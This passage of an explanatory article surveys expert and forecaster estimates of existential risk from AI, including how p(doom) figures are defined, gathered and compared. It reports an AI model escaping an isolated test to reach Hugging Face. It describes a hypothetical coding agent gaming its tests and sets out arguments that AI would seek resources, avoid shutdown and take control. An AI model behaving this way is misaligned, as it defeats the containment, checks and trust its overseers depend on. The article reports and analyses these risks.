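# Skeptics and Proponents of Existential Risk from AI, and How They Forecast

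## What the disagreement is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Forecasters who have studied the same arguments put the probability of this happening this century anywhere from about one in a thousand to one in five or higher. They disagree partly about how soon very capable AI will arrive and partly about how dangerous it will be once it arrives, though public argument tends not to separate these two questions.

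On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported the next morning that Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything) and was not clearly on track to get one.

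Two days later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, told readers not to worry about that scenario. He was answering Coxon, who had said on television that the human species might be gone in five years. Marcus cited Hubinger's post as good evidence of what people at the companies believe but poor evidence that they are right.

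Hubinger and Marcus both consider AI dangerous. They disagree about the chance that it kills everyone, though on the figures they have given, they differ by less than the headlines suggest. Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, and worries about systems that improve themselves. Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm, that the concentration of power in a few AI companies is highly dangerous, and that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may turn out to be among the worst things humanity has done. A year earlier, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put the chance of extinction at "maybe 3%", up from almost nothing a month before.

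Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that the more senior a company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on the subject inside the US Commerce Department, said that he now saw a "meaningful risk". Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". VandeHei and Allen noted that some critics suspected the companies of talking up their products to raise their valuations and invite favorable regulation. The argument continued into the autumn, when the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander traded open letters. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable. The following month, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When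 We Go?*, discussed the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

### What the numbers are about

The people who backed Coxon described different outcomes. Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans, and Marks of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano's phrase "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which humans could survive.

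Extinction is the narrowest of these and means that nobody is left, as would happen if an engineered virus killed every person. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) uses "x-risk" only in this sense. Gowers, a mathematician, says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also some collapses that leave survivors. Benthall (2026) found the parenthesis in Marks's phrase *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* grimly funny and asked what could be similarly bad. One answer is an unrecoverable collapse, which the Forecasting Research Institute defines as a period of at least a million years, starting before 2100, in which either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population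 stays below one million. If AI left half a million people alive and their descendants never grew more numerous, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. A disaster that killed half of humanity but let the rest rebuild within a few centuries would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe.

People informally call their probability of such an outcome p(doom). The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning and probability. It spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. The encyclopedia article *P(doom)* defines it more loosely, with an outcome that varies from one prediction to the next, which is closer to how people use the term.

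Two estimates are therefore comparable only if they are for the same event and the same deadline, and often both differ. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a figure of "maybe 20%", twice Hubinger's, but for a much broader event on a much shorter deadline. As Wennerberg (2026) quotes him in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Shlegeris was estimating the chance that within a year misaligned AI stops you from living normally, whether because you are dead or enslaved or because a major war has begun. Deadlines also change when people restate forecasts. Shendruk restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which is roughly Coxon's date and cuts Hubinger's ten years to about four.

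The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that expert predictions are often too vague for anyone to check. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a date and wait. Harford notes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die. Superforecasters are the generalists who do best under these rules. They have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. One might be a retired engineer who has spent several years beating most other entrants on elections, ceasefires and oil prices. A domain expert is someone chosen for knowledge of the subject, such as a virologist in a tournament about pandemics.

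Superforecasters like to start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. If a river has flooded in five of the past hundred years, 5% is a sensible first guess for the chance of a flood next year. AI risk has no such base rate. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. He concludes that when someone with Hubinger's job title gives a bare "10%", the title makes the figure seem more authoritative than it is. Others borrow a base rate from something that looks similar, such as earlier technologies or the fate of other species, and their estimates then depend heavily on which comparison they choose.

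Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, on one common definition, AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A system that could prove new theorems but could not do an accountant's job would fall short. Definitions vary a good deal, and so do forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. OpenAI had an alignment failure when a model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated from the outside world. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026.

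### How soon, and how dangerous

A single p(doom) with a deadline is the product of two judgments. Leaving aside disasters that less capable AI might cause, for any year T:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(AGI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given AGI by T)

Suppose one person thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Another thinks AGI has a 12.5% chance of arriving and an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Both put the risk of catastrophe within ten years at 10%, but they disagree about how soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. Evidence that AI is advancing fast should therefore alarm the second person far more than the first. A third person, who thinks AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in those ten years and a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, would put the risk at 0.9% and could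 easily be mistaken for someone who thinks AI is safe.

It helps to ask separately when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, thinks it could arrive soon and would be very dangerous. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write for MIRI that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Marcus takes the opposite position on both questions. He thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually, and he does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, now or "anytime soon".

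The other two positions get less attention. In 2021 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described superintelligent AI as a longer-term prospect that could threaten humanity as a whole. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, published the same year, he answers the objection that superintelligence may be hundreds of years away by saying that learning to make it safe could take even longer. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* is more agnostic but raises a similar worry. It argues that superintelligence is a matter of time and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.

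The clearest argument that AGI could arrive early and pose little danger comes from the forecaster Nuño Sempere. In *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) argues that even a method that correctly predicted when AI will pass human level would not show when the dangers of superintelligence will appear. AGI, defined precisely enough to forecast, might arrive without changing the world very much, however magical it would have looked to earlier generations. The argument is about danger, so someone who expects AGI next year can accept it as readily as someone who expects it in 2080.

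| | Danger high | Danger low |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrival soon** | Bensinger and colleagues: perhaps within a year or two, with extinction the expected outcome | Sempere's argument: AGI could arrive without the dangers of superintelligence arriving with it |
| **Arrival late** | Yampolskiy, in 2021: a longer-term prospect and a possible existential threat | Marcus: superintelligence eventually, but no machine takeover anytime soon |

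The best-known scenario in the top left cell is *AI 2027*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In one version, AI that automates AI research could lead to the death of almost everyone. The scenario covers both timing and danger, so a critic can reject it for its dates, its danger, or both.

### "Skeptic", "concerned" and "expert"

The word "skeptic" covers both the whole right-hand column of that table and the whole bottom row. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the journalist Casey Newton sorted opinion into people who think AI is fake and useless and people who think it is real and dangerous. Benjamin Riley objected in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* and counted at least nine kinds of skeptic, as Willison (2024) noted. Marcus also objected, calling Newton's division a false dichotomy in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary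 Marcus and AI skepticism*. He wrote that AI skeptics tend to document risks and to criticize people such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun for playing them down.

His own decisions support his point. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a global pause in AI development. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he declined two months later to sign the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who took "skeptic" to mean "unworried" would have expected the second decision but not the first. It is clearer to call someone who doubts that very capable AI will come soon a "timeline skeptic", and to keep plain "skeptic" for someone who puts the probability of an AI existential catastrophe very low or who, like Gold, denies that anyone can give a meaningful number.

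The labels have a partisan history. Yampolskiy says he first used "AGI risk skepticism" in a 2014 paper and "AI risk denier" in a 2015 one, and he modeled his definitions on the vocabulary of climate change denial. He treated skepticism as a problem and discussed how to reduce it among AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute made the word more neutral by defining it in terms of forecasts. After a 2022 tournament, it compared "AI-skeptic" participants, whose extinction forecasts were in the lowest third, with "AI-concerned" participants, whose forecasts were in the highest third. In 2023 it recruited eleven people for each side of a long structured debate, with skeptics under 1% and the concerned at 10% or more. Marcus's 3% would have put him in neither group. One participant on the skeptical side still objected to being treated as unconcerned, and another remarked that "for us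 a 1% risk is a high risk".

The label "expert" doesn't reliably identify a camp either. Yampolskiy complains that most AI researchers are not AI safety researchers, and compares them to cement specialists asked where to put the emergency exits. The two groups do give different estimates of the risk. A list in SSC Podcast (2023) gave 5–10% for the median machine-learning researcher and about 30% for the average person working on alignment. Safety expertise could explain the difference, but so could self-selection, since people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs making it safe. Policy specialists know about what governments and armies would do, but they disagree too. In September 2026, the Pentagon official and Christiano, a former head of safety at a government AI center, took opposite sides.

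Marcus would add that knowing how to build a model does not tell anyone how a war between humans and machines would go. The Institute's debate included two domain experts among the skeptics and eleven among the concerned. It had found the eleven through the wider effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Reports that experts put the risk at 20% or at 5% can both be true, depending on which experts were asked, so anyone who reports either figure should say who the experts were and who chose them.

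## How far apart the estimates are, and who gives them

Individual estimates span almost the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. People in the industry gave more estimates in the autumn of 2026. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

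The estimates people volunteer in public show how wide the range is, but not where most opinion lies. Finding that out requires asking everyone in a chosen group the same question, as several teams have done since 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. It recruited 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They answered 59 questions in four stages, in teams that debated their forecasts and wrote up their reasons. The Institute gave prizes for good written arguments.

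The Institute used reciprocal scoring for questions with dates after 2030, because forecasters can't wait until a date like 2100 to be rewarded for accuracy. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and the best guessers earned the highest scores. The method assumes that thinking hard about a question is a good way to predict what other careful people will conclude about it.

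The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. "Extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Tournament participants also estimated the chance of a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians for that, which are not estimates of existential risk, were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

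Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate for extinction was 0.088%. This would support the skeptics if people with better reciprocal scores were also more accurate over many decades, but nobody knows whether they are. The superforecasters also outscored the experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasting with each other, which helps them predict each other's answers whether or not they are right about AI.

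Afterwards the Institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times as high. Only about twenty experts answered, so these ratios are rough. Still, the ratio would probably have fallen much further if the two groups had disagreed mainly about when AGI would arrive.

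The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### AI researchers in 2023

The tournament's AI experts were few, and many had ties to people already worried about AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed a much broader group for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, whether or not they were interested in risk. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

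In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculates that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Only 15% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. His refusal shows that the questions can put people off, but not how many. If researchers who think the subject silly tend to drop out, the published figures are too high. Grace and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they paid participants and gave few hints about the topic in the invitation. They also found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. Only about a tenth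 of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so committed activists did not dominate the sample.

Between 2022 and 2023, the survey's respondents as a group came to expect very capable AI sooner but did not rate it as more dangerous. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023 they moved that date to 2047. In a separate question, respondents assumed that such machines would exist and estimated how good or bad the long-run effect would be. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

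Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that its results were coming soon. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. A researcher could hold that policy preference while putting the chance of extinction at 1%, or while worrying about something else.

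### The expert panel in 2026

The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 and plans to run for three years. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Institute also puts the questions to members of the public.

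In the eighth round, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

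News reports tend to leave out the condition "supposing it happened". Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would reach even odds of AGI sometime between 2050 and 2065, rather than in 2050. Those views include a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The median expert's conditional probability was 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065.

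Results are also easy to misdescribe when a question asks panelists what the panel will think. The Institute revised its report on the first round and the announcement *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error in how it had presented one such question.

In the ninth round, on risk, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe. It kept the tournament's threshold, defining a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Hubinger puts the chance of a much worse outcome, the death of everyone within ten years, at more than 10%.

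The panelists also forecast the same catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The Institute summarizes this as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

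Timing affects these experts' estimates a good deal, but even a early arrival of advanced AI leaves them well below Hubinger's. When told to assume that AI overtakes the best humans within four years, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity this century. Some of the panelists who gave low figures expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act.

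Most experts and superforecasters on this panel expect AI to cause smaller disasters, so a low estimate of catastrophe is compatible with expecting serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

The experts on the panel disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. They also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence.

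### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models as well. Its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, reports the median forecast of four leading models from different model families. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). On September 10 the medians for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

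The AI models' median estimates are higher than the human experts' figures, about three times as high for 2050. But the models' estimates varied. For 2050, the estimate from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 7.5%, while the estimate from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 1.5%, which is below the human median. With only four models, the median can shift noticeably when the Institute replaces one with a newer model. Models that can search the web can also find human forecasts, so their estimates are not an independent check.

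In November, Kauk ran a larger and simpler test, putting the 2023 researcher question, word for word, to 241 language models without web access. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied far less than those of the human researchers. They are not independent estimates, because the models learned from overlapping text, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the agreement plausibly reflects an average of what people have written. He also found that more expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, but price is only a loose guide to capability.

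### Experts, superforecasters and safety researchers

None of these groups consists mainly of people who work on AI risk. In February 2026, the organizers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed people who do, and 59 attendees agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

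| Survey and date | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, June–October 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| Persuasion tournament, June–October 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12%; 2.13% |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
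| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050; 2047 |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.3% by 2030; 2% by 2050; 5% by 2100 |
| AI-model dashboard, September 2026 | Four AI models | AI kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% by 2030; 6% by 2050; 12.3% by 2100 |
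| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 AI models | Same question as in October 2023 | 10% |

Many experts are closer to the skeptics than to the people who work on AI safety. The panel's 5% by 2100 is for the death of a tenth of humanity, so its figure for extinction should be lower. In the 2022 tournament, the medians for extinction were between a sixth and a quarter of those for catastrophe. If the same holds for the panel, its median expert would put extinction by 2100 at around 1%. This rough guess leaves out futures in which AI takes control without killing many people, which the summit's question included. But when the Institute set up its 2023 debate, it classed people as skeptics if their estimates were below 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the medians of the debate's two groups as 0.12% and 20%.

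The machine-learning researchers of 2023 are harder to place. Their 5% is closer in percentage points to the skeptics' 0.12% than to the concerned group's 20%, but it is about 42 times the skeptics' figure and only a quarter of the concerned group's. Ratios seem fairer for comparing small probabilities, since moving from 0.1% to 1% is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 20% to 21%. By ratio, the typical machine-learning researcher in 2023 was closer to the concerned group, and only the 2026 panel clearly supports the claim that experts lean toward the skeptics.

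Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. In the 2022 tournament they were more doubtful than experts about both fast progress and high risk, but on the panel they now expect AGI three years earlier. That gap means little, because the median expert's own middle range runs from 2039 to 2065. The change in forecasts over time is more informative. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026 both groups raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much, according to Forecasting Research Institute figures.

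This weakens the popular explanation that superforecasters gave such low estimates of risk because they had not noticed how fast AI was improving. They may have raised their estimates of catastrophe too. If they haven't, their remaining disagreement with the experts must be about how dangerous AI is.

The summit's attendees now stand out on timing. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, even though their definition included most physical jobs, which should have pushed the date later. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates would account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

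### Who ends up on which side

One theory is that skeptics don't know the arguments. To test how well experts knew them, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. He asked how familiar they were with technical terms and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

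One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. It is central to the case for worrying about AI. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but in his table 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. The two figures cannot both be right, but by either one, most of these experts did not know the idea. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with this and similar concepts.

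Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off and thought the risks were overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The second group knew more AI safety terms and included more safety researchers. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

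Field concludes that the gap in knowledge appears to influence how people assess the risk. His data fit self-selection just as well, since people who are already worried may read about AI safety. Most of his safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship program he was affiliated with, and they would have learned the vocabulary there whatever their reason for joining. There were also very few of them, probably seven, since every average he gives for them is a multiple of one seventh.

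Skeptics could also blame ignorance for the other side's view, arguing that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. They would have the same kind of evidence, since Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

A better test is to survey the same people before and after they hear the arguments, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Kestin and Soares adapted the 2023 researcher question and told respondents to assume that AI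 companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The added assumption and AI's progress since 2023 may each explain a little of the gap, but most of it must come from who chose to attend an evening lecture with that title. In the same pre-talk survey, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates polled on the same statement in 2024.

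The event gives each explanation some support. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Learning the arguments, or at least hearing them from an able advocate, raises concern among newcomers, though nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. That group is too small to show a trend, but it gives no sign that more knowledge always means more worry.

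The answers from before the talk favor the other explanation. In this audience, people who knew little about AI risk arrived just as worried as people who knew a great deal. The 2022 tournament also counts against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the case. Its superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments with people who disagreed with them, and their final estimate was 0.38%.

Worried people probably seek out the subject, and newcomers probably become more worried when they meet the arguments. Grace and colleagues likewise found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which could have the same two explanations. But the evidence does rule out attributing skepticism in general to a lack of information.

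### What wording, averaging and recruitment do to the numbers

The 2023 researchers answered several versions of the extinction question, and their answers were not logically consistent. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Another asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, which also includes causes such as a war fought with AI weapons. The narrower event should get a lower probability, but 51% of respondents gave it at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general question. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

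The answer format also affects the estimates. When Grace and colleagues had people divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for the worst was 9%. When people were asked for a single probability of extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 16.2%. The five-outcome question assumed that highly capable machines would exist, so if anything its figure should have been higher. People apparently gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign some to the good outcomes.

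The public's estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. As part of the tournament project, college graduates put extinction from AI at 5% when asked one way and at about 1 in 15 million when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Experts' estimates are probably steadier, but the tournament's background material showed participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

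AI researchers tend to name other worries when a survey question doesn't mention extinction. In 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers, of whom 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. The team also asked what worried them most about AI. Its article on the answers, from Responsible AI UK, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Answers to an open question show what comes to mind first, so a researcher who worries most about disinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for it.

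The word "catastrophic" causes the most confusion, because different estimates set different thresholds for it. In June 2026, the University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. These experts, 272 specialists from 37 countries according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 used a much higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people.

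Writers can also make AI researchers sound calm or alarmed by choosing which average to report. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, almost exactly the pattern of 2023. The two highest answers account for nearly three quarters of the mean, but lowering both to 11% would not change the median. The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is more useful to someone who has no idea which researcher is right and gives each an equal chance, because then a few people who say 70% should count for a lot.

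Recruitment probably affects the estimates most. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may well have cared more about the subject. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' extinction estimate, but such an interval doesn't account for bias in who was recruited.

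In 2022 AI experts put a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. In 2026, after four years of rapid progress, the panel's experts put the same kind of event at 5%. The Institute was probably asking different people, though experts may have become less worried as AI improved. Some coverage also quotes the tournament's figures without saying who gave them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent". That was the AI experts' median, and the tournament's superforecasters gave about an eighth of that.

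## The case for a high risk

People who put the risk at 10% or more do not all share one theory. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply from a company that safety researchers accuse of helping to destroy the world, complains that there is no standard argument to answer. It settles for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the nearest thing. Still, most people in this camp would accept some version of five steps:

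1. AI will come to exceed human ability by a wide margin at almost everything.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
3. An AI with unintended goals will usually have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, whatever those goals are.
4. Competition pushes developers to build and deploy such systems anyway.
5. People cannot stop an agent that is much more capable than they are.

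If all five steps hold, people permanently lose control of their future and may well die. The evidence is strongest for the early steps and weakest for the last one.

### Superhuman ability

A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers face none of these limits, and a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model at once. Nobody has found a reason to think that human intelligence is the highest that physics allows. If AI can also do AI research, each generation of systems helps build the next one sooner.

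Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks this could happen very quickly. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published on November 16, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), his reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He also cited estimates by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

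AI should do best at mathematics and well-specified tasks, since developers can check the answers and train on them. It is less clear that this ability carries over to running a company or winning a war. Patel's interview also raises the question, awkward for Christiano, of why revenue growth is slowing if progress has doubled. These doubts concern when superintelligence will arrive more than whether it will.

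### Unintended goals

Developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, and more than one goal can produce the same score. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. An agent that aims to write working software and an agent that aims to pass the tests will behave alike until they can edit the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies are building software they do not understand, and call the work closer to alchemy than science (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*).

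They also compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but people came to like sex and sweet food, which had gone along with reproduction in the past, rather than to care about leaving as many descendants as possible. People later invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which nobody could have predicted from the behavior of early humans.

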